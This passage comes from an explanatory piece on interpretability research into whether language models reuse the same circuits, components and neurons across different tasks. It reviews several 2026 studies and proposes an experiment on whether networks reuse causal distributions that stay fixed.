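Examples of the same task thus relied on mostly the same components, but so did examples of different tasks. By contrast, disabling a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task far more than disabling another task's neurons, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

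These results do not clearly support either view of reuse. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block while using different neurons in it, so sharing a block is weak evidence of sharing a mechanism. The lack of recurring neurons is weak evidence against sharing, because a network can spread one mechanism over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. They found preliminary evidence that circuits built from learned features, which combine the activity of several neurons, do not solve the problem either.

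The result also depends on the measuring method. For the same task, the two methods found component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) gives a clearer example of reuse, a small circuit that tracks how much of a target length remains. The researchers recorded the output of the circuit's attention heads and searched unlabelled text for other places where the model used the circuit. They found that the model also used it to predict where a tweet quoted in a news article would end and to lay out tables made of text characters. The internal representation of length was also largely the same as one that earlier work had found in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, during a line-wrapping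 task.

This resembles the reusable rules in Liang and colleagues' scheme, but counting down is a calculation the model performs, whereas P(Y | X) in the hospitals describes a process in the world. The finding makes it more plausible that a network could store such a process once, but it does not show that any network does.

Other work suggests that reuse has limits even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether the circuit found for one variant of a task also explains the model's behaviour on another, using 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. For some pairs, none of them in arithmetic, neither circuit explained the other variant, which suggests that the model used different mechanisms for what people would call the same task.

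A shared component may also do different things in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. An attention head could respond to different facts, or its output could affect later components differently. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which suppressing groups of neurons that tend to be active together impaired performance, and amplifying them sometimes improved it. Such experiments show that a group of neurons matters for a task, but a group can matter for two tasks without performing the same calculation in both.

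Longer training does not necessarily increase reuse either. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, through its pretraining. The share of components that recurred between examples of a task peaked within the first 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then declined. This is evidence against the idea that training steadily consolidates mechanisms, but it comes from one small model and measures components rather than mechanisms.

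None of these experiments used environments in which researchers knew which mechanisms stayed fixed. Researchers could test the question more directly by training two networks on artificial records, one from environments that differ through interventions on exposure and the other from environments that differ through selection by illness. They could then retrain each network on a changed P(Y | X) or P(X | Y) in one environment and see whether its predictions changed in the others. If both networks reused whichever distribution had stayed fixed during training, the network trained on selection by illness would have learned a shared relation that runs from effect to cause.
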